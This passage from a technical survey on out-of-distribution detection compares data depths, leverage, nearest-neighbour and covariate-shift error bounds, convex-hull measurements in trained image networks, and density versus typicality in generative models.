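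A score tied to the axes can do much better if the shift follows one of them. In the 100-dimensional example, scoring each input by its largest absolute coordinate gives an AUROC of about 0.99. But if the same shift is spread evenly over all 100 axes, each coordinate moves by only half a standard deviation, and this score hardly changes. So a depth that avoids collapsing to zero can still dilute a shift confined to a few directions, and fixing this requires some knowledge of which directions matter.

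Spatial depth also has a weakness when the data's spread differs between directions. A depth is affine invariant if it doesn't change when the data and input are stretched, sheared, rotated or shifted together. Half-space, simplicial and Mahalanobis depth are affine invariant. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (2014) show in *The Spatial Distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related Quantiles and Depths* that the quantiles behind spatial depth transform along with the data only under shifts, uniform rescaling and length-preserving transformations such as rotations. If 99 axes have a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a shift of five standard deviations along that last axis adds only 0.25 to a squared distance of about 99, which is too little to notice. Rescaling the data by their covariance first would fix this, but it requires the covariance matrix, which spatial depth otherwise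 doesn't need.

### Repairs and their costs

Computing the half-space depth of a point x requires searching all directions for the one in which x is most extreme. Even approximating this depth is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in general. In *The random Tukey depth* (2007), Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes proposed trying only k random directions and taking the smallest share of data found beyond x. Rainer Dyckerhoff independently proposed the same method.

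In high dimensions, random directions are nearly always the wrong ones. In 100 dimensions only about one in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the line from the centre to x. Briend and colleagues analysed the consequences for log-concave distributions with equal spread in every direction:

- For most points, which have a depth near zero, a fixed number of random directions is enough for a given accuracy.
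- For points near the maximum depth of ½, slightly more than d directions are enough.
- For any depth in between, k has to grow exponentially with d, and with fewer directions the result stays close to ½.

The accuracy for most points is again only in terms of absolute error. With 100 directions, a typical input from the 100-dimensional Gaussian scores about 0.003 instead of 8×10⁻²⁴, which counts as accurate by this measure. Much of the variation in scores among inputs comes from which random directions the program drew. For the five-standard-deviation shift, the AUROC falls from 0.87 to about 0.7.

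Briend and colleagues also give an example of a shift that the random version misses almost entirely. The data are spread evenly over a cube, and x is at the centre of one face. No data lie beyond that face, so the true depth of x is 0, but the random version gives at least ¼ with high probability unless k is exponentially large.

Other repairs replace the worst direction with an average over directions. Integrated rank-weighted depth (2019) takes the share of data on the less populated side of x for each random direction and averages these shares. It is a special case of integrated dual depth, which Antonio Cuevas and Ricardo Fraiman introduced in 2009. Their version allows any one-dimensional depth in place of the smaller share. For a round Gaussian in many dimensions, a typical input has a rank-weighted depth of ¼. In the 100-dimensional example, the shift lowers this to 0.23, a drop of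 about 1.6 times its normal variation, so the shift is diluted as much as with spatial depth.

The average also has to be taken over enough directions. With 100 directions, choosing them at random adds noise of about 0.014 to each score, more than the score's normal variation of 0.011. With 10,000, the noise is 0.0014. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to d, much more slowly than exponentially.

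Half-space mass is the expected share of the data in a random half-space that contains x. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) apply it to a language model's latent representations, approximating it with 10,000 random directions and 32 training points per direction. They point out that it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, which is difficult in high dimensions, or assuming that the mean and variance exist. However, the algorithm only places the boundary within a limited range along each direction. Inputs beyond the same end of that range get the same value for that direction, so the score levels off far from the data.

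Depths designed for curves show the same trade-off. Band depth measures how often a curve stays entirely between two or more curves drawn at random from the data. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri proved that band depth is zero for almost every path of a Brownian motion, because such paths keep crossing each other. Modified band depth measures the share of time that a curve lies between them, so it does not collapse to zero, but a curve that behaves wildly for 1% of the time loses very little depth.

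Bočinec and colleagues still score each point by its worst direction, but they exclude directions in which the data's spread is below a threshold β. Their regularized projection depth is positive at every point, for any distribution, as long as some directions remain. Because of the exclusion, it is not fully affine invariant. It also never divides a departure by a spread smaller than β, so an input that breaks a very regular pattern in the data by an amount small compared with β loses hardly any depth.

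Castellanos and Mozharovskyi instead start from a new interpretation of half-space depth. They label every training point +1 and the input x −1, with half of the total weight on the data and half on x. The half-space depth of x is then twice the lowest error rate any linear classifier can achieve. For example, if the best boundary through x leaves 10% of the data on the wrong side, the error rate is 5% and the depth is 0.1. If x is outside the convex hull of the data, some boundary makes no errors, so the depth is zero.

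Their loss depths replace the error rate with a loss that a computer can minimize efficiently, such as the loss used in logistic regression, and add a penalty on large weights. The penalty leaves some loss even when x is outside the hull, and the amount depends on how easy x is to separate. Without the penalty or some other limit on the weights, the classifier could separate any such point with a loss as close to zero as desired. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi prove that the estimation error shrinks like 1/√N if the weights and the lengths of the data vectors are bounded. The bound on length matters because the length of a vector with d comparable coordinates grows like √d.

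The main drawback of the loss depth is that it requires a separate training run for every input. On nine public outlier-detection datasets, the version based on a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, had the best AUROC on four, and local outlier factor, a nearest-neighbour method, had the best on three. The choice of classifier also matters a great deal. On one dataset, changing only the classifier moved the AUROC from 0.33, worse than guessing, to 0.99.

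The table compares the depths. Typical values are for a new input from a round Gaussian.

| Depth | Definition | Typical value as d grows | Cost of estimating it | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | Smallest share of data on one side of a hyperplane through x | Falls exponentially; 8×10⁻²⁴ at d = 100 | About 1/depth training points; NP-hard search | Affine |
| Simplicial | Chance that a simplex of d + 1 random points contains x | At most 2^(−d) | Sample version is zero outside the hull | Affine |
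| Projection | 1/(1 + largest standardized distance in any direction) | About 1/(1 + √d) | Covariance matrix, or a search if based on medians | Affine |
| Regularized projection | The same, without directions of low spread | Positive; depends on β | Search over directions; choice of β | Not fully affine |
| Mahalanobis | 1/(1 + m²) | About 1/(1 + d) | d + d(d+1)/2 parameters | Affine |
| Spatial | 1 − length of the average unit arrow | 0.29, varying by about 1/(4√d) | About N·d operations per input | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling |
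| Random Tukey | Half-space depth over k random directions | About 0.003 for k = 100 | k exponential in d at intermediate depths | Shifts, uniform scaling; rotations only on average |
| Integrated rank-weighted | Average share of data on the smaller side of x | 0.25, varying by about 0.11/√d | Directions in proportion to d | As for random Tukey |
| Half-space mass | Average share of data in a random half-space containing x | Stays above zero | About d operations per direction and input | As for random Tukey |
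| Logistic loss depth | Loss of a penalized classifier separating x from the data | Positive; depends on the penalty | One training run per input | Rotations about the origin |

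## Mathematical results linking distance to prediction error

Depths and distances describe only the inputs. Whether a model is wrong at an input also depends on the function it has to learn, so every theorem that relates distance to error must assume something about that function. The simplest assumption is that the function is linear.

### Leverage in linear regression

Suppose each training label is yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ, where the noise terms εᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the N training inputs. Least squares estimates the coefficients as β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and substituting y = Xβ + ε gives

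β̂ − β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The covariance of β̂ is therefore σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and the prediction xᵀβ̂ at a new input x has variance

σ² · h(x), where h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

h(x) is the leverage of x. Since the prediction is right on average, this variance is the whole expected squared error relative to the true function. A new label adds its own noise, so the expected squared error against the label is σ²(1 + h(x)). Fadnavis (2026), in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, points out that the residual at a training point instead has variance σ²(1 − h(x)). Residuals therefore tend to be smallest at outlying training points, even though new predictions are worst near those points.

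Most regressions include an intercept, which is a feature that always equals 1. If we centre the other features at their mean, the intercept column is orthogonal to them, and XᵀX splits into N for the intercept and NΣ for the rest. This gives

h(x) = (1 + m²)/N,

where m is the Mahalanobis distance of x. With an intercept, leverage is thus squared Mahalanobis distance on another scale.

With 1,000 training points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, a typical new input has m ≈ 10 and a leverage near 0.1, while an input twice as far out has a leverage near 0.4. Both almost certainly lie outside the convex hull of the training points. Doubling the distance doubles the typical error relative to the true function, from 0.32σ to 0.63σ, but raises the typical error against noisy labels only from 1.05σ to 1.18σ.

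Shifting an input by five standard deviations along one of 100 axes raises its leverage only from about 0.10 to 0.13. This dilution makes the shift hard to detect from leverage, but the small increase is correct for linear regression, because the error variance rises by only a quarter.

There is a close relation to the convex hull. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and its weights νᵢ solve

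h(x) = the minimum of Σνᵢ², subject to Σνᵢxᵢ = x and Σνᵢ = 1.

The hull test looks for weights that meet the same two conditions with none of them negative. Leverage allows negative weights but increases with the size of the weights. In the four-corner square of the first section, the centre has a weight of ¼ on each corner and a leverage of ¼. The outside point (2.5, 2) has weights of −½ on (1, 1), ½ on (2, 1), 1 on (2, 2) and 0 on (1, 2), and a leverage of 1.5. For a typical new input in the 100-dimensional example, about 46% of the weights are negative, but most are tiny. In *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, Fiedler and Lucia (2023) prove a version of the leverage identity that also allows an inexact reconstruction of x, with a penalty, and describe the result as a soft approximation of the hull.

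Fadnavis used leverage to set the width of prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of new labels. In simulations with a linear function and constant noise, coverage differed by 4.5 percentage points between inputs of low and high leverage when all intervals had the same width. Making the width proportional to √(1 + h), where h is the leverage, cut this gap to 0.1 points. On CPU Activity, a real dataset, the same correction only reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 18.8. Errors on that dataset did vary with leverage, but hardly any of the variation followed the formula.

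### Last-layer and kernel approximations for networks

A network with a linear output layer is a linear regression on its latent representation e(x). If we hold e fixed and treat only the output weights as uncertain, the prediction variance is σ² times

e(x)ᵀ(EᵀE + λI)⁻¹e(x),

where the rows of E are the latent vectors of the training inputs and λ is a penalty on large weights. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that this variance has the form of a Mahalanobis distance, which gives the latent version of that distance some theoretical support. However, the formula uses the overall spread of the training data, whereas detection methods usually measure the distance to the nearest class mean.

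The penalty λ matters most in directions where the training data don't vary. In a small example by Fiedler and Lucia, the latent vectors of three training points lay on a line in two dimensions, so λ alone determined the variance away from that line. The training data provide almost no information about λ, and the value that fitted them best made the network overconfident. Fiedler and Lucia therefore propose choosing λ with separate validation data.

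A more complete approximation linearizes the network in all its parameters. Each input then has one feature per parameter, namely the derivative of the output with respect to it. The inner product of two such feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel κ(x, x′), and the variance is proportional to

κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + sI)⁻¹k(x).

Here K holds the kernel values between training inputs, k(x) holds those between x and the training inputs, and s depends on the noise. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it.

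Researchers disagree about whether using the full network to estimate variance is better than using only the last layer. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer variance is too small because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, found the two approximations comparable across regression, classification and language tasks. In their theory, which concerns randomly initialized networks, the full-network version had an advantage only when the number of training points far exceeded the network's width, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. Both groups could be right, since multiplying every variance by the same factor would correct an underestimate without changing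 how inputs rank.

Both approximations treat the features as fixed and the true function as linear in them. A real network learns its features from the training labels, and the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training only in the limit of infinite width. Fiedler and Lucia acknowledge that these assumptions will fail for arbitrary inputs far from the data. The variance can fall there if the latent vectors shrink towards zero, which is one way a network can revert to a constant prediction.

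The kernel formula also has a meaning that doesn't involve random weights. Without noise, its square root s(x) satisfies

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · s(x),

where f̂ is the kernel method's prediction and ‖f‖ measures how complex the true function f is in terms of the kernel. As *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains, s(x) is the worst-case error over all functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. The bound applies only if f belongs to the kernel's own space of functions.

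### Nearest neighbours and functions of limited slope

Nearest-neighbour bounds replace linearity with a limit on slope. Suppose that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ S‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. If there is no noise and we predict the label of the nearest training point, the error is at most S · r₁(x). With noise, averaging the labels of the k nearest points gives

expected squared error at x ≤ S² · r_k(x)² + σ²/k.

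A larger k averages out more noise but includes neighbors that are farther away. For data that fill d dimensions, the distance r_k to the k-th nearest neighbor is about (k/N)^(1/d), and the best k gives a squared error of order N^(−2/(2+d)), a classical result that *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) restates. Halving this error takes 2.8 times as much data in one dimension and about 2×10¹⁵ times as much in 100 dimensions.

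In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the nearest of 1,000 training points is about 11.5 away from a typical new input, farther than the centre of the distribution, which is about 10 away. Even with a million training points, the nearest is about 10.2 away, so the nearest-neighbour bound allows an error of more than 10S. But by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a function with slope at most S has a standard deviation of at most S over a standard Gaussian in any dimension. Predicting the function's average everywhere would therefore have a typical error of at most S, about a tenth of what the nearest-neighbour bound allows.

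The distance still varies, rising from 11.5 to about 19.5 for an input at twice the typical radius, so it passes the variation test. At these distances, however, the theorem is no longer informative about the error.

The bound is much tighter when the data have few factors of variation. Samory Kpotufe proved in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) that the rate depends on the dimension of the data near x instead of the number of coordinates. For example, if 1,000 training points lie on a circle of radius 1, every new point on the circle is outside their hull, but the nearest training point is on average only 0.003 away, so the error is at most about 0.003S.

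### Measures of covariate shift

These bounds concern one input at a time. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, from P in training to Q in use, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Some measures of how much Q differs from P appear directly in error bounds.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare how much of each distribution lies in a ball B(x, r) of radius r around x. With distances scaled so that the input space has diameter 1, the transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

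P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · r^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for essentially every x that Q can produce and every r up to 1. Some cases:

- If the density of Q is at most a fixed multiple of the density of P, then γ = 0.
- If Q is uniform on [−1, 1] and the density of P falls to zero at the origin like |x|^a, then γ = a.
- If P fills a cube and Q lies on a flat slice through it, γ is the difference in dimension.
- If Q puts any of its probability outside the support of P, then γ is infinite.

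The value of γ depends on which distribution supplies the training data. Training on the cube helps with predictions on the slice, but γ is infinite in the reverse case. If label probabilities have limited slope and Q spreads evenly over d dimensions, the best achievable excess error of a classifier falls like N^(−1/(2+d+γ)), with no further assumption about the noise. The shift therefore slows the fall in error as much as γ extra dimensions would.

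Because the transfer exponent depends on the worst location, it can be too pessimistic. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over new inputs instead:

ρ_h = the average, over x drawn from Q, of 1/P(B(x, h)).

The expected number of training points within h of x is N · P(B(x, h)), so ρ_h/N is roughly the average of one over the number of usable neighbours. For a method that averages all labels within h, Pathak and colleagues prove that

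expected squared error ≤ c · [S²h² + (σ² + max f²) · ρ_h/N],

with c a fixed constant. The two terms have the same roles as in the nearest-neighbour bound. They also show that, in one dimension, no method can improve on the resulting rates in the worst case.

In one example, Q is uniform on [0, 1] and P has density 2x, so training points are scarce near 0. The transfer exponent predicts a squared error of order N^(−1/2), while ρ_h gives N^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The difference is roughly tenfold with a million training points. Few new inputs fall near 0, so the scarcity there has little effect on the average error.

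Both measures become infinite when inputs can be arbitrarily large. In *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov (2026) replaces them with the average of p(x)^(−γ) over new inputs, where p is the training density, and examines which values of γ keep this average finite. If training inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and new inputs follow one with mean 2, the average is finite only for γ < ½. The guaranteed squared error then falls at nearly N^(−1/2), compared with N^(−2/3) without the shift. The theory covers exponential tails but excludes Gaussians, whose tails are too thin. Extra smoothness doesn't necessarily help. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that no number of bounded derivatives makes up for too little training density where the new inputs fall.

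### Distance relative to a class of functions

How much a shift in inputs harms prediction depends on the class of functions. Let training inputs be uniform on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and new inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. The transfer exponent is infinite, and for a function with slope at most S, the error at 0 can be as large as S however many training points there are. But if the function is linear, the average leverage is 1.14/N for the new inputs and 2/N for the training inputs, so predictions are more accurate on average in the gap than at the training inputs.

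Russo and Van Roy give a general definition of this dependence in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). An input x depends on the training inputs, relative to a class of functions, if any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree at x. The largest possible disagreement at x is then a distance from the data:

- For linear functions whose squared differences on the training inputs sum to at most ε², it is ε√h(x).
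- For functions with slope at most S that agree exactly on the training inputs, it is 2S · r₁(x).

The convex hull fits this scheme too. A ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many networks, computes max(0, w · x + b). An input x is outside the hull exactly when some such neuron outputs zero on every training point and a positive number at x. If w has length at most 1, the largest such output is the distance from x to the hull. The hull test is therefore also a test about functions, but the class of functions is so flexible that nearly every new input in high dimensions could be a surprise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the longest possible sequence of such surprises is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, but that this worst case can be overly pessimistic.

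### Wrong rules that fit the training data

All of these guarantees fail if the true function is outside the assumed class, as in King and Zeng's example of the straight line and the quadratic curve. The error can then be many times larger than an estimate based on leverage. For example, suppose x is standard normal, the true function is x + 0.05(x² − 1), and the noise has variance 1. If a line is fitted to 1,000 points, its prediction at x = 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.32 but differs from the true function by about 5.

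Leverage computed from learned features can miss a larger error. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal throughout training and the correct label is x₁, but the network's latent representation keeps only x₂. The network then fits all the training data perfectly, as does an agent whose learned goal agrees with the intended one throughout training. At x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 0.5, the network predicts 0.5 instead of −3, an error of 3.5, but its latent leverage is ordinary. More training data with x₁ = x₂ would lower the leverage without changing the error.

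Leverage computed on the raw inputs would flag this case. XᵀX has no inverse when x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the prediction variance is unlimited at any input where they differ. But leverage would also flag the same input for a network that had kept x₁ instead, even though that network's answer would be correct.

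## Measurements of where test data lie in trained networks

Training a network rearranges the data, so new images that lie outside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space might lie inside it in a good image classifier's latent space. A 2021 study found nearly all test images outside the hull there too. A 2022 study compressed the latent space of similar networks to a few dimensions and found nearly all test images inside the hull.

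### The hull in pixels and in latent space

Balestriero and colleagues ran images through ResNet-18, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 latent dimensions at random, and measured the share of test images that fell inside the convex hull of the training images. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images, the share was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

They repeated the count with an untrained ResNet-18 and with random linear combinations of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull in 10, 20 and 30 dimensions. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits. The trained network had learned from ImageNet in all three rows.

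| Images | Random mixtures of pixels | Untrained ResNet-18 | Trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

The 1% for ImageNet is also an upper limit for the full 512-dimensional latent space. An image that is a weighted average of training images in all 512 dimensions is the same weighted average in any 30 of them, so adding dimensions can only move images out of the hull. The 1% is close to the 2% limit that the half-space bound gives for a typical Gaussian point in 30 dimensions with the same amount of data.

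Training made little difference, except on MNIST, where the results also varied a lot between random choices of dimensions. On ImageNet, far more test images fell inside the hull at 30 dimensions with the random mixtures of pixels than with the trained network. Balestriero and colleagues say the latent figures are low because latent vectors behave more like Gaussian samples than pixels do. So a network can make classes easy to separate without bringing new images into the hull.

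In pixel space, when images were cropped to a central patch or shrunk, the share of test images inside the hull became negligible well before the patches or images reached full size. Tabular data can have the same problem with far fewer dimensions. Yousefzadeh and Cao found in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) that a considerable portion of the test points lay outside the hull in a dataset with only 23 features and more than a million samples.

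### Distance to the hull

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of its training set in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 test images were also all outside the hull in the last hidden layer of a trained ResNet, even though that layer has only 64 dimensions.

He then measured how far outside they were, by searching for the weighted average of training images closest to each test image. These are the distances for CIFAR-10 in pixel space, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255:

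- from the hull to the farthest test image: about 3,500;
- between two training images, on average: 4,838;
- between the two closest training images: 701;
- between the two training images farthest apart, which is the hull's diameter: 13,621.

An image has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 3,500 amounts to changing each of them by about 63, which is too much to dismiss as noise. The test photographs were still much closer to the hull of the training set than random images were to the hull of other random images, so the photographs share something with the training set that hull membership does not measure.

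*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the hull of the training set ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Distance to the hull therefore passes the variation test that membership fails. In pixel space, however, much of this variation reflects brightness, since the images farthest from the hull were mostly white or black. In the last layer, the farthest images could plausibly lack similar examples in the training set.

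Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, tested whether being outside the training set's convex hull affected classification. He replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest point of the hull and had the network classify that point. In pixel space, this cut accuracy from above 90% to 33%. In the last layer, where the test images were also outside the hull, it did not change accuracy.

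For 78.3% of the test images, the hull in the last layer was closer than the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. One exception, an image of a bird with parallel wires above and below it, was 2.14 from the hull and 0.37 from a boundary. When Yousefzadeh removed the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the nearest boundary rose to 1.23. He proposes using the two distances together to find ambiguous images.

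Distance to the hull can be misleading by itself. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it, and Yousefzadeh found that standard attacks move images towards the hull in the last layer. In one case, the original image was 0.85 from the hull and the altered image was 0.64, so by this measure the misclassified version was the more familiar one. The attack did show up in the distance to the nearest decision boundary, which fell from 2.49 to 0.0001.

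### Compressing the last layer

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted that test data lie outside the convex hull of the training data in high dimensions, but argued that the number of units in a layer overstates how many dimensions the layer uses.

He trained two kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10: multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and convolutional networks, which look for local patterns across the image. All of them had 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then proceeded in three steps:

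1. He trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs it, on the 128 activations that the training images produced. The middle layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units.
2. He passed the reconstructed activations of the test images to the original network's output layer, which he left unchanged, and measured the accuracy.
3. He checked how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images in the coordinates of the middle layer.

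If the accuracy matches the original network's, the middle layer has kept what the classifier needs. Bonnasse-Gahot first tried this on artificial data with ten classes whose centres varied in a known number of dimensions within a 32-dimensional space. The accuracy stopped rising when the middle layer reached that number of dimensions.

On the image data, eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy. Better networks needed fewer dimensions. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull with up to eight dimensions, and about half did with 16.

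These percentages fit well with those in the table above, where roughly 90% of test images were inside the hull at 10 dimensions and between 21% and 52% at 20 dimensions in the trained network. In both studies, the share of test images inside the hull falls at a similar rate as dimensions are added, but the studies differ on how many dimensions to count.

Preserving accuracy on ordinary test images is a fairly weak requirement, though. Like the classifier that places an airplane among the cats, the autoencoder can discard features that would set an unusual input apart, so such an input could land in the middle of the hull. Balestriero and colleagues showed a stronger version of this problem using the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but after eight common methods reduced the data to two dimensions, many corners appeared to be inside.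 Their example is more extreme than Bonnasse-Gahot's case, since two dimensions can't hold eight independent factors and he checked that his compression preserved accuracy.

### Hull membership against nearest-neighbour distance

The 16-dimensional version is the most useful one for the prediction test, because about half of the test images are on each side of the hull's boundary. Images inside the hull also tend to be closer to the training data, so a simple comparison of accuracy inside and outside would mix the two up. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore fitted a logistic regression with both:

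log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · distance + c · inside + e · (distance × inside),

where "distance" is the distance to the nearest training point and "inside" is 1 for images in the hull and 0 for the rest.

Distance from the training data mattered most, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. Being inside the hull also helped for perceptrons on MNIST, but this effect was unreliable across the other networks and datasets. Misclassified images were farther from the training data than correctly classified ones, both inside and outside the hull. This was also true in the original 128 dimensions, where the difference was larger for better networks.

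The exception was the multilayer perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, where some distance measures did not follow this pattern. Bonnasse-Gahot points out that these networks performed poorly, and he thinks the exception supports his view that good networks are the ones that place new inputs close to training data. He may be right, but a warning signal is less useful if it is least dependable in the networks that make the most mistakes.

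The experiment has other limits. One of his measures, the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, can't be computed without already knowing that class. The regression results show how statistically significant each factor was, but not how well it would rank mistakes. All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so none was unfamiliar in the sense of the detection test.

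Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) provide independent support from physics in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*. They studied models that predict energies and forces in groups of atoms. The models were ridge regressions (linear models with a penalty on large weights) on hand-designed features, not deep networks. All test points were inside the hull when the researchers kept only the two directions in which the features varied most, but almost none were when they kept 10 to 20. In one collection of datasets, a noticeable share stayed inside, but these were exact copies of training points.

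Zeni and colleagues concluded that hull membership gives no information about accuracy for such models. The local density of training points, estimated from the nearest neighbours, did track the average error, although the relationship depended on the features and the material. Their models were most accurate only when they used so many directions that most test points were outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that a few dimensions are enough may therefore not apply to other tasks, or it may depend on using an autoencoder, which can follow curved data, whereas Zeni and colleagues used a linear method.

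### Why the hull depends on the coordinates

Bonnasse-Gahot explains the conflict with an example of two neurons that respond to a single quantity s, each most strongly at its own preferred value. For illustration, let the responses be exp(−s²) and exp(−(s − 1)²), and let the training set consist of s = 0 and s = 1. A test input at s = 0.5 is halfway between the two training points, so it is inside their hull.

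If we describe the three inputs by the neurons' responses instead, the training points become (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), and the test point becomes (0.78, 0.78). The hull of the training points is the straight segment between them, whose midpoint is (0.68, 0.68), so the test point is now outside the hull even though the inputs and the training set haven't changed. The same happens for every other value of s between 0 and 1, because the responses trace a curve that bulges away from the segment.

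*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) illustrates data on a curved surface with a more familiar example, the locations of phones on Earth. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, a new phone would always be outside the convex hull of the others, as on a circle, but nearly every new phone is inside the hull when the locations are plotted by latitude and longitude.

Bending the coordinates can change hull membership for every test point at once, unlike stretching them, and trained networks bend them a great deal. Yousefzadeh found that a straight line between two images in pixel space became a highly curved path in the last layer. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports related distortions in networks trained on MNIST, using the pattern of active and inactive units as coordinates. In networks that reached high accuracy, the largest distortion grew with depth.

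Both sides can therefore be right. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that most predictions are probably close to interpolation along the curved surface that contains the data, and also extrapolation in the sense that they fall outside the data's convex hull.

One argument for preferring the last layer's own coordinates is that the output scores are linear in them. If the network labels every training image in a group "cat", it gives the same label to any weighted average of their latent vectors, that is, to any point in their hull, though the label may be wrong. The autoencoder's coordinates don't guarantee this, because the path from its middle layer to the output scores is not linear. But the last layer's guarantee has little practical use when almost no test image is inside the hull.

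Nearest-neighbour distance also depends on the coordinates, but it usually changes more gradually. In the two-neuron example, the test point at s = 0.5 is 0.5 from the nearest training point on the original line and 0.47 from it in the plane of responses.

### Larger and newer networks

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Bonnasse-Gahot's comparison of membership and distance on a larger or more recent network. The closest attempt is Yousefzadeh's *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023), which adapts his hull measurements to a Swin Transformer, an image network with 1,536 units in its last hidden layer. The paper's results section is still a placeholder, marked "To be added", but the paper does report that finding the closest point of a hull took about 100 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, so the network's size is no obstacle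 to the measurement.

The paper gives one result for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Assigning each test image to the class whose hull was closest in the last layer gave 94.35% accuracy, compared with 94.37% for the network's own output. Distances to the class hulls were therefore nearly enough to match the network's accuracy, even though hull membership was useless for the test images in his earlier experiments.

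Two recent studies support the importance of proximity to the training data, but neither compares it with hull membership. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), the average distance from test images to their nearest training image correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the error of convolutional networks on four tasks, such as counting cells. These are correlations between averages, so they could be high even if distance were a poor predictor of which individual images a network gets wrong. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) represents each MNIST image by the parameter derivatives used to compute the neural tangent kernel. After a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters in this representation, while 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Greater similarity between training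 and test data was associated with higher accuracy.

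## Experiments with density and typicality in generative models

Hulls, depths and distances compare an input with the training points. A generative model instead estimates the training distribution, so it can give a probability density p(x) for any input. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that users should not trust a network's answer when the input has a low density. Deep generative models made this practical for images, but they often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

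### Why high density does not mean typical

In a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

−ln p(x) = ½‖x‖² + (d/2) ln(2π),

so the density is highest at the centre. For d = 100, it is about 5×10²¹ times higher there than at radius 10. But 99.5% of samples lie between radius 8 and radius 12, and the ball of radius 1 around the centre holds only about 2×10⁻⁸⁰ of the probability. Probability is density times volume, and the volume near radius r grows like r^(d−1), which outweighs the falling density until r is close to √d.

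The typical set is the region that holds nearly all of this probability. Its definition uses the entropy H, which is the average of −ln p(X) over random points X from the distribution. A point x is typical, for a chosen tolerance ε, if

|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For the Gaussian, the left-hand side equals ½|‖x‖² − d|, so the typical set is a shell around radius √d. Information theory defines typical sets for long sequences of independent draws, but the definition also applies to a single input with many coordinates. *SCOPED* (2025) uses the definition this way to build a detector from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data.

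The centre is the deepest point, but in 100 dimensions it is as atypical as a point at radius 14.1. This makes sense for photographs, whose average is a grey blur. However, the two-sided typicality score also penalizes ordinary inputs that are unusually central. For a shift of five standard deviations along one of the 100 axes, its AUROC is about 0.8, compared with 0.87 for distance from the centre.

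### House numbers with higher likelihood than familiar photographs

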